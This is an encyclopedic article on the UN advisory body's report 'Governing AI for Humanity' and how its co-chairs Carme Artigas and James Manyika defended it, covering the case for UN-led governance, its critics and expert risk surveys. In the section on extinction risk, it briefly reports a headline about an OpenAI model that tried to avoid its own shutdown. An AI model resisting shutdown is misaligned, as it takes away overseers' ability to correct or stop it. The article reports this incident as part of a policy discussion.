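# Carme Artigas and James Manyika on the UN report "Governing AI for Humanity"

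## The advisory body, its two chairs and where they spoke

*Governing AI for Humanity* is a report on how the world's countries could govern artificial intelligence (AI) together. The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 experts, wrote it for António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN). The body published an interim report on 21 December 2023 and a final report on 19 September 2024. Its chairs were Carme Artigas, who was Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI when the work began, and James Manyika, who was and still is a senior executive at Google. For about a year, the two explained and defended the body's ideas in press briefings, interviews and talks.

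Their case started from the claim that no arrangement for governing AI includes all countries and holds developers to account, which the advisory body calls a "governance deficit". Interviewers and critics pressed the chairs on whether the UN was the right place to fix this, how to weigh AI's dangers against its benefits, and how much power any new institution should have. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, has since acted on some of the proposals. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI rules, both of which the UN traces to the report.

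### A group that could only advise

Guterres had suggested such a group in a 2020 roadmap on digital cooperation, according to the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). He launched the group in New York on 26 October 2023. In his speech, which the UN published as *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he asked for first recommendations by the end of that year on the international governance of AI, on a shared understanding of its risks, and on ways AI could speed up the Sustainable Development Goals. UN members agreed in 2015 to reach these 17 goals, such as ending poverty, by 2030, and Guterres admitted that the plan was "in deep trouble".

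Diplomatic talks determined the timetable. Guterres wanted the recommendations to feed into negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that governments planned to adopt at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. A report published much later would have come too late for its main readers.

The advisory body had no authority over anyone. Artigas told reporters in Geneva in August 2024 that it was a consultancy body for the Secretary-General, who would decide whether to turn its advice into a formal proposal to member states (briefing transcript, United Nations, *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology*, 2024). Guterres told journalists in January 2024 that the UN itself "has no power and no money", which he called an advantage because it left the UN with no interests to protect (United Nations, *Secretary-General's joint press encounter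 with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*). Still, Henshall (2023) reported for TIME in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* that the group's advice could decide the form of a future UN agency for AI, if governments wanted one.

Guterres's envoy on technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, ran the office that picked the members, with input from other UN organisations. Slides by the advisory body's secretariat, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), list more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. A press release for the final report, the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), puts the number of nominations at over 2,000. The 39 members came from 33 countries and included government ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners. Guterres said that half came from the Global South and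 that women outnumbered men by one. The members included Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane. At least two were Chinese. All served in a personal capacity, so Manyika did not speak for Google there, nor Artigas for Spain.

Members bound by that rule still have employers. Before the launch, a reporter asked a senior UN official about conflicts of interest. According to Henshall, the official replied that impartiality would "come about organically" from putting various interests on the same table. That answer relied entirely on the mix of members. In Geneva ten months later, another reporter asked whether technology companies had too much say in the group. Artigas said they did not, pointing to the members from academia and non-governmental organisations, and added that a co-chair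 sometimes had to act as a referee. That is a fair description of the job, but both chairs had ties to parties with a stake in AI governance. Manyika worked for one of the largest AI developers throughout, and Artigas spent her first two months as chair in government, negotiating a law on AI.

### From the first meeting to a majority consensus

The members first met online on 27 October 2023, the day after the announcement, and published an interim report eight weeks later. They split into one working group on opportunities, one on risks and several on governance. Manyika said that "by one count" they held 400 meetings among themselves in just over two months. The secretariat's slides show more than 40 working-group meetings for that period. The two figures may count different things, but the smaller one is safer because Manyika gave his offhand.

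Marietje Schaake, a member from Stanford University, told the journalists at Davos that some colleagues had wanted to "put a marker down" and name institutions at once. She had argued for modesty because she thought nobody could credibly announce how to govern AI worldwide after six weeks of meetings. Her view prevailed, and the interim report listed functions that somebody ought to perform, such as scanning the horizon for new risks, but left the question of who should perform them until the following year.

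The advisory body then asked for comments until 31 March 2024 and received over 250 submissions from more than 150 organisations and 100 individuals. The members met in person in New York on 7–8 December 2023, in Geneva on 11–13 March 2024 and in Singapore on 28–29 May 2024. In Geneva they also met UN agencies with a stake in AI, in fields from health to meteorology. They organised 18 "deep dives", expert sessions on single subjects such as education, children or peace, and surveyed several hundred experts on the risks they expected. By the UN's count, more than 2,000 people took part in all.

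At Davos, Manyika announced a meeting in East Africa, most likely in Kenya, but the UN AI Advisory Body's own timeline shows only the three cities above. The lack of an East African meeting is awkward for a group whose chief complaint was that rich countries discuss AI without the Global South, though the secretariat does record consultations in every region.

Governments followed the advisory body's work from outside. Around 18 of them responded to the interim report at a meeting in January 2024, and the body briefed member states during its work. But when a Reuters journalist in Geneva asked whether states had been part of the process, Artigas answered that the people the group had consulted for the report were independent experts, "hundreds of them". Diplomats negotiated the Global Digital Compact separately over the same period.

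The UN AI Advisory Body says the final text reflects a "majority consensus", meaning that members affirmed broad agreement but did not have to endorse every point. So when either chair says "we" in an interview, they are speaking for most members on most of the report, without committing all 39 members or any of their employers.

### Carme Artigas and James Manyika

Artigas trained as a chemical engineer and spent most of her career in business. She worked at Procter & Gamble, ran the European venture capital fund of the telecoms company Ericsson, and co-founded Synergic Partners, a data analysis company that the Spanish operator Telefónica bought in 2015. In January 2020 she became Spain's first secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. In that job she led negotiations on the European Union's AI Act while Spain held the EU presidency in the second half of 2023. She left office at the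 end of that year and has since been a senior fellow at the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, according to *Carme Artigas*, a profile by the Spanish bank Santander.

Manyika grew up in Zimbabwe, studied electrical engineering there and went to Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship, where he wrote a doctorate in AI and robotics. He then built his reputation at the consultancy McKinsey. Stanford HAI's *James Manyika*, a profile by the university's AI institute, lists him as a former chair and director of the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's economic research arm. For most of the time the advisory body existed, he was Google's senior vice president for research, technology and society. He was also vice-chair of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised President Biden. He is now a president at Google and its parent company Alphabet, and sits on an AI commission convened by the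 International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, as ITU's *Commissioner — James Manyika* records. In 2026 he was publicly disputing the gloomier forecasts about AI and jobs, according to Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*.

Between them, Artigas and Manyika knew how to write a law on AI and how a company builds the technology. Manyika presented this as a strength, telling journalists at Davos that the members' other roles, including his own in Washington and Artigas's in Brussels, connected the UN's work to rule-making already under way elsewhere.

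### The appearances and the records they left

The chairs mostly spoke separately, to different audiences, and the records of what they said vary widely in quality. Some are full transcripts that include their hedges and digressions, while others are news stories of a few hundred words in which a journalist chose the quotations.

The first round came with the interim report on 21 December 2023. The press release, the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), has a short statement from each chair: Manyika's is about what AI could do for science, healthcare and the climate, and Artigas's is about human rights and the need for a global approach. On the same day they published an op-ed, *What Global AI Governance Must Do* (2023), with two other members of the group's executive committee, Schaake and the political analyst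 Ian Bremmer. A week later, on 28 December, her last day in office, Artigas talked to the UN's own news service. UN News' *The UN’s role in setting international rules on AI* is an edited set of questions and answers from that conversation, made for the general public, with an audio version by Lennon, in *Will the world get to grips with AI in 2024?*

Manyika spoke at Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum gathers business and political leaders each winter. The 2024 meeting ran from 15 to 19 January (Whiting, *From Sam Altman to António Guterres*, 2024). He appeared with Guterres, Gill and four other members of the advisory body before reporters from the Financial Times, Politico, Agence France-Presse and elsewhere. Artigas could not come. The UN's nearly verbatim transcript is the best evidence of how the group argued inside its meetings, partly because the reporters kept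 asking. One asked whether 400 meetings followed by months of consultation might turn into a talking shop.

The records from spring 2024 are of Artigas's appearances, and they are thinner. On 13 February she joined a panel on the advisory body, which is listed in the programme in the World Governments Summit's *H.E. Carme Artigas* (2024). In May she spoke to Lusa, Portugal's national news agency, at a telecoms industry congress in Lisbon. Two summaries of that interview quote her. Notícias ao Minuto's *UN advisory board report on AI due by mid-July* covers the coming report and her doubts about a UN agency, and Portugal Resident's *Disinformation tries to make us trust nothing* covers trust and the media. Both reach English readers in translation, so their exact wording should be treated with some caution. At the end of the month she addressed an ITU conference by live link from the Singapore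 meeting, and ITU's *AI Governance Day* summarises her remarks in six points and one quotation. On 11 June she led sessions at a technology fair in Málaga. The organisers' press release, the Digital Enterprise Show's *Carme Artigas, Wendy Hall y Linghan Zhang abordan los retos y riesgos* (2024), gives November as the date for the final report, which she had expected by mid-July when she spoke in Lisbon and which appeared in September.

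On 27 August Artigas briefed the UN press corps in Geneva alongside Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a university lecturer from Senegal and fellow member. The 37-minute session came three weeks before the report's publication, so she declined to reveal the recommendations and talked about why the world needed them. The transcript is machine-generated and contains errors. In it, Artigas becomes "Ortigas", and she appears to refer to "nine members" a few minutes after Ndiaye has given the correct number, 39. She also denies that governance is "an innovator", where she must have meant an inhibitor, the word she used on American television the next month.

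That television interview aired on the public broadcaster PBS on 20 September, the day after the final report came out. Hari Sreenivasan interviewed Artigas for the programme "Amanpour and Company", and PBS's *U.N. Report Warns AI May Increase Global Tech Inequality* (2024) has the full transcript, with a few inaudible gaps. The caption still gives the title of her Spanish post, which she had left nine months earlier. The interview is the longest record of Artigas defending the finished recommendations, and it aired two days before governments decided on the Global Digital Compact.

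The Summit of the Future opened in New York that Sunday, 22 September. Artigas had told the Geneva reporters to expect an official presentation of the report there with Guterres. Artigas and Manyika also wrote a joint op-ed, *Unlocking AI's Potential for All*, dated 23 September on Project Syndicate's *James Manyika* page. This time they signed alone. Newspapers in several countries, including the Jordan Times, ran the op-ed.

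Manyika did most of the public speaking that autumn. On 24 September, the news site Semafor interviewed him on stage in New York at an event called "The Next 3 Billion". Its *Global South risks becoming victim to ‘AI divide’* (2024) is a brief news story with a few direct quotations. On 16 October he was the guest on "Possible", a podcast hosted by the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Aria Finger. According to the topic timings in Possible's *James Manyika on global AI and inclusion* (2024), the UN work takes up about six of the episode's 47 minutes, followed immediately by a demonstration of a Google research tool. Artigas spoke again in November, to business leaders at the Fortune Global Forum in New York. In *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want an international…*, Burleigh (2024) reported for Fortune on Artigas's objection to creating a global AI agency.

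The fullest account from Manyika is a conversation in December 2024 at Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, which published a complete transcript. Gillian Tett, a Financial Times columnist who also heads a Cambridge college, interviewed him before an audience in the room and online. Manyika was there as much for Google as for the UN. The company had released a new AI model the day before, two of his colleagues had collected Nobel Prizes that week, and Tett did not raise the advisory body until well into the talk. But governments had by then adopted the Global Digital Compact, so Manyika could describe how they had received the proposals, which Artigas had not been able to do in Geneva or on PBS.

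## Why the chairs wanted AI governed through the United Nations

The chairs argued that no single country or specialised agency could govern AI, because it crosses borders and affects every sector. By 2024 governments had started many international initiatives, but most countries belonged to none of the main ones. Only the UN, the chairs argued, included every country. Most critics accepted that AI needs international cooperation but disputed the rest of the argument.

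### From a borderless technology to a universal forum

In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body began its case for international governance with how companies make and sell AI. Companies draw minerals and training data from around the world and release general-purpose systems in many countries at once, so a careless decision in one place can harm people elsewhere. The advisory body argued that without a shared framework, competition tempts governments and companies to cut corners.

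In Geneva, Artigas called AI "horizontal" and said that UN agencies do excellent work, but only within their own fields. UNESCO, for example, deals mainly with ministries of education, science and culture, and ITU with telecoms ministries. The advisory body counted 29 documents on AI from UN and related organisations, on subjects from children to policing, and none is binding.

The second step was about who takes part. Governments had launched about three international AI initiatives a year before 2023, Artigas said, then six in 2023 and seven in the first half of 2024, and none of them was globally inclusive. To show this, the advisory body took seven initiatives from outside the UN and checked which countries had endorsed each one:

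- the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies (2023)
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in Britain (2023) and in Seoul (2024), counted separately.

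"Governing AI for Humanity" looked at seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 68 were party to at least one, and 118 to none.

| UN regional group | Countries in the group | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
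| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The figure of 118 is more informative than the figure of seven. The seven countries are the G7, and no other country could be party to a G7 statement, so any sample that includes one will give much the same result. A country was counted among the 118 only if it had endorsed none of the seven texts.

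The advisory body's count left out regional initiatives and gave countries no credit for belonging to the European Union or the African Union. It also excluded the UN's own texts, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, a commentary on a leaked draft written for the Washington think tank Brookings, objected that the count overlooks other ways of taking part. For example, the G7 invites African Union leaders to its summits, and all UN members had a part in adopting the UNESCO text. He named 19 countries from the Global South that had joined at least one forum. But 99 countries would still be outside even if the count had missed all 19. The UNESCO example also supports the chairs' case, since the text that everyone adopted came from a UN agency.

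In December 2023, both chairs signed an op-ed with Bremmer and others that said of the UN that "only one institution has the inclusive legitimacy needed" to organise a global response. Manyika told Semafor that it should not be acceptable for the Global South to have no part in shaping how the world governs AI. In Geneva, Artigas called the UN the only organisation with a proven record on global governance, though she gave no example. The advisory body made a more modest case in its final report. It conceded that the UN is "far from perfect" and relied on the UN's membership and the international law that its members have already accepted.

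### Equity, effectiveness and efficiency

In the United Nations transcript of the Geneva briefing, Artigas gives three reasons for acting globally. Equity means that all countries share AI's benefits and burdens and remain free to experiment with their own approaches. Effectiveness means that countries learn from one another, including those they disagree with, and do not compete by lowering their safety standards. Efficiency means linking the organisations that already work on AI and building on existing commitments.

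Effectiveness is the reason most likely to persuade a rich country that cares little about fairness. If only some countries adopt a safety rule, developers can work in the others. The advisory body wrote that a prohibition on some kind of AI, comparable to the ban on human cloning, would work only if the whole world accepted it and somebody monitored compliance. But it noted that the most advanced systems, arguably the most important to control, were becoming more expensive to build. That weakens the argument for a universal forum, at least for now, because if only a few countries can afford the most dangerous systems, an agreement among them would cover most of the danger. That agreement would have to include China, which is not in the G7.

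On PBS, Hari Sreenivasan asked Artigas whose law all these countries would follow on copyright, human rights or free speech. She replied that people mix up ethics, governance and regulation. Ethics is about how companies and governments ought to behave, and governance is the set of instruments that get them to behave that way. Regulation is one of those instruments, as are market incentives, oversight boards and treaties. Countries could therefore keep different laws and still take part in shared governance. She said the EU's AI Act was Europe's way of doing things and need not suit everyone. She wanted every country and company to meet a "bare minimum": AI should serve the common good and respect the UN Charter, international law and human rights.

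This answers about half of the question. Governments have already agreed to these texts, so nobody has to negotiate a minimum from scratch, but they interpret the texts differently. Artigas gave the example of social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. The EU bans it, but she said that other parts of the world widely accept it. The UN would have to either treat social scoring as a breach of the minimum and confront the governments that use it, or accept a minimum that allows something Europe considers intolerable. Artigas left such limits to national governments, which avoids the dispute but leaves it unresolved.

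### "Form follows function"

At Davos, Manyika had described how the group meant to get from principles to institutions. "Form follows function", he told reporters, meaning that the group would first agree on what the world needs done and only then on who should do it. The interim report lists seven functions, arranged from soft to hard, starting with experts assessing where AI is heading and ending with somebody enforcing binding rules.

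The approach was partly a response to people who wanted to start from an existing institution. Two popular choices were the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. According to the United Nations transcript, Manyika said most members had looked at these models and concluded that "we can't just do a copy and paste", because AI raises new questions.

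He did not say which questions, but outside reviewers did. Experts at a London workshop pointed out that the evidence on climate is relatively stable while AI keeps changing, as summarised in the Royal Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance*. Kerry added that climate scientists can draw on a vast store of observations, whereas only a small group of experts can see most of the data on AI. The IPCC's pace is also a problem, since an assessment takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024) noted in *Should the UN govern global AI?* that bodies like the nuclear agency took decades to set up and required treaties.

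The advisory body soon moved from functions to institutions. On 25 March 2024, while the consultation on the interim report was still open, it briefed governments on a set of proposed institutions, including a scientific panel and a global fund. Lynch (2024) described the presentation in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, written for Devex, a news site on international development. The diplomatic timetable gave the members reason to hurry, but they proposed some of the institutions before they had received all the comments on the functions.

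A Financial Times reporter asked at Davos what the members had disagreed about. Manyika said they differed in outlook, with members from the Global South tending to be optimistic about AI and worried about being excluded from it. Some members had wanted to concentrate on long-term risks and others on existing problems, but he said this argument did not last. They had also debated how soon to pick an institution. Other members played down the disputes. Schaake said she was struck by how much the group agreed, and that most of the discussion came from people pressing the causes they cared about, such as women or young people. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony called it a learning process.

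Manyika added that he had never found the debates "politicised", because people argued from their expertise. Guterres concluded from this that a large consensus is possible if the discussion stays out of politics. But the 39 experts served in a personal capacity, not as government representatives, so their agreement is weak evidence that 193 states will agree. Guterres also said that heavy politics could undermine a consensus.

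### A slow and divided organisation

When the reporter at Davos raised the risk of a "talking shop", Manyika described how the members had organised their meetings and the coming consultation. Gill, the UN technology envoy, thought it better to consult too much than too little. Both replies were about procedure and did not address the reporter's question of whether the talk would lead anywhere. Guterres was more candid and said the UN could be "simply a platform" if that was all its members wanted.

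Gillian Tett pressed harder at Chatham House eleven months later. She said many people would "do an eye roll" because they saw little chance of the UN doing anything or of the United States and China agreeing. She asked whether the UN was the right place or the world needed a new body to police AI. Manyika replied that no other place brings all countries together. He was willing to debate whether the UN's agencies are effective, but praised the UN as "a convening mechanism for the entire world to hear what everybody thinks". As evidence, he said the members, and apparently the governments they briefed, had quickly agreed to base AI governance on human rights, international law and the public interest. The arguments began over whether to create a treaty or an agency.

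Tett fairly summed this up as agreement on principles and disagreement over execution. Manyika gave a good answer to doubts that the UN can bring governments together and listen to them, but he left open Tett's question about policing AI.

Sceptics such as Kerry and colleagues had already called the UN's role essential because it can bring together more countries than the OECD or the G7, but they did not want it to displace other efforts or become the single governing body. Writing alone six months later, Kerry argued that small groups of like-minded countries move faster than the UN's 193 members, whose interests are very different. His best example was a G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which won the support of 53 countries within months. He preferred a network of overlapping forums because if one fails, the others can carry on. He also thought the advisory body had shown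 a need for global cooperation and then called it a need for global governance.

The chairs' stated views agreed with much of this. Artigas said in Geneva that the UN would complement existing initiatives and take up issues that a subset of countries or companies could not handle alone. But she also wanted the UN to have an "umbrella role", coordinating the work and preventing overlaps, and Kerry objected to that kind of "superstructure".

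Governments were divided too. In the spring of 2024 the Biden administration circulated a confidential paper that called any new UN panels, funds or mechanisms for AI "premature". Lynch reported that the paper also rejected putting the UN system at the centre of international work on AI. A Chinese diplomat said in the same negotiations that the UN should be "the main channel for AI governance". Diplomats also described a turf war inside the UN, in which ITU and UNESCO argued that they already did what Gill's office was proposing.

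Events since then have supported both sides. Oweke (2026) reviewed the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*. The summits attracted attention and money but seldom turned pledges into lasting, coordinated action. Their focus also moved from safety in 2023 to investment in Paris in 2025. Oweke has a side in the dispute, having once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, but the summits' record still counts against Kerry's hope that smaller forums would achieve more.

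The split between the United States and China has since deepened. The Biden administration had worried mostly about duplication. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration rejected a global framework and urged governments to treat AI as an opportunity. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that September that China was not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. Tett's doubt about the two countries was therefore well founded.

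Manyika's narrower claim has held up better. Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) reported that several heads of AI companies had backed a call to slow development, and that one of them, OpenAI's Sam Altman, was due to brief the UN Security Council. The UN can still get important people to come and talk. But the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) found no consensus among governments and companies on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them.

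### Human rights law and what the UN would add

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who wanted the UN to have a role. One example is *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (Kaye, 2024). Kaye, an American law professor and former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, agreed with the advisory body that a few companies and states hold most of the power over AI while the harms fall unevenly. He also praised the body for turning to the UN Charter and human rights law.

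Kaye complained that the interim report did not explain what this law requires. It never mentions the UN human rights office, although that office had done significant work on AI. It also omits the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which cover the duties of states and the responsibilities of companies when businesses cause harm. Kaye suggested taking a specific harm, such as election disinformation, and working out which laws apply and which bodies could act.

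Kaye also doubted that the advisory body's proposals suited the problem it had identified. The body wanted "interoperable" rules, meaning national rules that work together. Kaye asked why a country should fit its rules to those of another with a very different approach to data, and who besides multinational companies would gain. If concentrated power was the problem, he wrote, competition law was an obvious tool, but the interim report does not mention it.

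Other reviewers also found it unclear what the UN would add. The trade economist Hildegunn Kyvik Nordås (2024), in *Thoughts on the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, asked for a systematic check of which problems existing institutions could handle before anyone proposed new ones. For the time being, she preferred to leave AI to the specialised UN agencies. At the Royal Society workshop, which the advisory body co-hosted, experts could not tell how the proposed functions would fit with work by UNESCO and the G7, or what would happen after someone reported an AI incident to the UN.

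In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body fixed the most obvious omissions. The report cites the Guiding Principles and says that human rights must be at the centre of AI governance, a principle that had won the strongest support in the consultation. It also suggests that the human rights office lend staff to a new AI office and advise on accountability, which is much less than the central role Kaye had asked for. The report gives two reasons for interoperability. Stopping countries from undercutting one another's rules is a real answer to Kaye, but reducing "regulatory friction across borders" is the benefit to multinational companies that he had suspected.

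Artigas said nobody was better placed than the specialised agencies in Geneva to judge AI's effects in their fields, such as the International Labour Organization on work and the UN's intellectual property agency on copyright. The advisory body, she said, was only "saying who should meet to find the solution". This should reassure Nordås that the agencies would keep their subjects, but it does not provide the check she had asked for. Kerry found the same gap in the leaked draft. He accepted that poorer countries lack access to AI's benefits, but the draft did not identify which tasks in managing AI's risks nobody was yet doing.

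### A Google executive as co-chair

The reporter in Geneva who asked about company influence did not name Manyika, and neither did Artigas when she pointed to the other groups among the members. Ndiaye, the Senegalese member beside her, said that a body meant to include everyone had to include companies, and that he saw no problem with it. Both replies were about how many seats companies had, and neither addressed the fact that a co-chair has more influence than an ordinary member.

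The text of the reports is better evidence, and much of it is critical of industry. The final report says that the concentration of decision-making in the technology sector "cannot be justified" and that companies often decide for themselves whether to comply with principles. Kaye noticed that the interim report seems to welcome self-regulation early on but later describes it as "self-policing". Artigas told the Geneva reporters that the main gap was in company accountability, because private laboratories now do most AI research and need not publish it. She wanted continuous monitoring. A group under industry's control would have had little reason to take these positions. The interim report does not address competition law, which could be due to company influence or haste, and the public record does not show which.

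Manyika's own answers show why the question keeps coming up. At Chatham House, Tett asked whether he worried that so few companies were driving AI. He explained that only a few could afford the computing power and predicted that smaller and open-source models would change this, but he proposed no rule to bring that about. An online viewer then asked whether technology bosses really wanted regulation. Manyika said that Google considered AI "too important not to regulate" and that good rules should also enable its benefits. In support, he cited his UN colleagues from the Global South, who had insisted on counting missed uses of AI as a risk. Their concern was genuine, but it also suited Google, so a listener could not tell whether he was speaking as the UN co-chair or as a company executive.

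According to the Council on Foreign Relations, when governments negotiated the scientific panel that grew out of the report, they argued over how independent it should be from governments, but there was wide support for protecting it from the big technology companies.

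## What the chairs said about AI's dangers

Artigas and Manyika both took AI's dangers seriously, but they talked more about disinformation, inequality and people missing out on AI's benefits than about people losing control of AI, which neither considered the main danger. Events in 2026 have made that view harder to defend, at least for AI systems that act on their own.

### Misapplication, misuse and missed uses

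In his first account of the risks, recorded in the United Nations transcript from Davos, Manyika said the advisory body had thought in categories rather than trying to list every risk. Some risks come from the technology itself, such as bias or poor performance. Others come from how people use it, through misapplication (using AI for something it does not suit) or misuse (using it to do harm). Members had also pressed for a category that stuck in Manyika's mind, "missed uses".

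In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body defined missed uses as failing to take up and share AI's benefits because people do not trust it or lack what they need to use it, such as skills or effective governance. One example is flood forecasting, which the report mentions as a public-interest use of AI. Manyika told Chatham House that Google was forecasting floods for about 700 million people in over 100 countries, and that five to seven days' warning can save lives. A country would miss out if nobody there was trained to act on the forecasts, or if people ignored them because they distrusted AI. Funding is often lacking too. The report cites an analysis in which only 10% of grants for AI projects serving the Sustainable Development Goals went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries.

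If lost benefits count as a risk, a government that bans or delays AI is also taking a risk.

The advisory body called a complete list of AI's risks "a fool's errand" because the technology and its uses change so fast. It sorted risks by who or what could suffer: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. The economic risks include both overuse and underuse of AI. Sorting risks this way helps a ministry see whom to protect, but it suits harms to particular groups, such as children, better than a loss of control that could threaten everyone at once. Loss of control is not among the examples under the four headings, although "Governing AI for Humanity" says elsewhere that nobody understands AI well enough to fully control its outputs.

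Manyika included loss of control among the dangers he described at Chatham House in December 2024. He also spoke of performance failures, such as made-up answers; misapplication and misuse by anyone from "two people in a garage" to governments; and complex changes to society, for instance in education and work.

### A pause in research and the risk of extinction

In 2023 some leading AI experts called for a pause in research until governments had agreed on rules. When UN News asked Artigas that December whether they were right, she called the idea "a little bit naive". She wanted to speed up research so that people could find solutions. She thought the real existential risk was that "we all become mad" because we can no longer believe what we see, hear or read, and she dismissed the fear of robots killing everyone.

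Manyika faced a similar question a year later at Chatham House. An online viewer had seen a headline about an OpenAI model that tried to avoid its own shutdown, and asked whether he worried about keeping AI under control. Manyika did not think the world was "anywhere close to anything like that", but he thought people should be working on the problem now if there was even a 0.0001% chance of it.

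Existential risk usually means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Manyika used the term in that sense and thought the danger was remote, while Artigas redefined it. Manyika's position is easier to adapt to new evidence, because if a one-in-a-million chance justifies some work, a larger chance justifies much more.

Artigas sounded less dismissive later. In Geneva she said the advisory body had considered short-, medium- and long-term risks. On PBS she named safety as a long-term risk and warned that some harm might be impossible to reverse. Even in the December interview she had said AI "can continue evolving without human agency", which is one reason other people fear losing control of it.

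Good evidence supports her worry about trust. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes how people's shared ability to tell truth from falsehood is gradually weakening. It cites researchers who found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024. Because deepfakes exist, liars can also dismiss real evidence as fake. In experiments with AI models that developers had tuned for persuasion, false claims were as convincing as true ones. All this could badly damage democracy, but Artigas gave no reason to think it threatens human survival.

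Her argument against a pause has held up less well. Faster research makes AI safer only if safeguards improve at least as quickly as AI's abilities, and the scientific panel found in July 2026 that safeguards were improving more slowly. Some heads of AI companies have since backed a slowdown, and they can hardly be naive about the technology.

### What the advisory body's experts feared

Artigas told the Geneva reporters to expect some interesting results from a survey of experts, the Risk Global Pulse Check. The office of the UN technology envoy ran it for the advisory body in May 2024, and 348 experts in 68 countries responded. The office asked them how fast they expected AI to develop and spread, and who they thought was most at risk. The main question was how concerned they were that AI's harms would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. They rated their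 concern from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), for AI overall and for 14 kinds of harm.

Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned, and half had become more concerned in the previous three months. The table gives results for seven of the 14 harms. "Western" respondents are nationals of western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel or Türkiye.

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average score, Western / other | Average score, men / women |
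|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% | 4.28 / 4.13 | 4.02 / 4.43 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 / 4.20 | 4.05 / 4.20 |
| Inequality from control over AI | 74% | 4.06 / 4.14 | 3.95 / 4.28 |
| Human rights violations | 61% | 3.70 / 3.86 | 3.49 / 4.12 |
| Environmental harms | 55% | 3.51 / 3.57 | 3.29 / 3.83 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI, including loss of control | 42% | 2.95 / 3.28 | 3.01 / 3.26 |
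| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 / 2.98 | 2.88 / 3.16 |

Artigas had said that perceptions of risk differ between countries and even between women and men, and the survey supports this. Women were more worried than men about all 14 harms. Technical expertise, which more of the men had, does not explain the gap. Among respondents with no experience of training or developing AI, women averaged 4.17 for overall concern and men 3.82. By region, Africans were the most worried and people from Asia and the Pacific the least.

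Respondents from outside the West were also more worried than Western respondents about AI acting on its own. This counts against the idea that rich countries worry about losing control of AI while the Global South cares only about access.

The envoy's office recruited the sample from its own networks and the advisory body's, including participants in the body's expert sessions, and added people whom early respondents suggested. Only 127 of the 348 respondents had experience of training or developing AI, and only 13 came from Eastern Europe. The results therefore reflect the views of people close to the UN's work and may not hold for AI experts in general.

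The 18-month horizon, which ended in November 2025, matters even more. An expert who feared losing control of AI in 2030 could honestly have answered "not concerned", so the low scores for autonomous AI are weak evidence that experts thought the long-term danger was small. The office also left missed uses out of the 14 harms, so the survey doesn't show how they rank against the others.

### Autonomous weapons, energy and water

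Military use of AI came second in the survey. Artigas said on PBS that the advisory body wanted a treaty in 2026 to ban autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. She saw no need for a new forum because the "Geneva Convention" already provided one. She probably meant the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments discuss these weapons in Geneva.

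The UN AI Advisory Body put it more carefully in the final report. By its count, 120 states supported a new treaty. Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted governments to finish negotiating it by 2026, and the body urged them to do so. It also asked for clear red lines against unlawful uses, including letting AI choose and attack targets by itself, and wanted states to require manufacturers to carry out legal and technical reviews of their weapons.

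Leaving military AI to existing talks avoided duplication, but it also limited the scientific panel to assessing non-military AI, so the panel cannot examine the experts' second-greatest worry.

Artigas was blunter about the environment. Hari Sreenivasan asked her on PBS whether the way companies were developing AI was making the climate crisis worse. "Absolutely," she replied, and called its consumption of energy and "especially of water" unsustainable. She wanted software companies to meet the same environmental requirements as other industries, and hoped the scientific panel would show them how to be more efficient.

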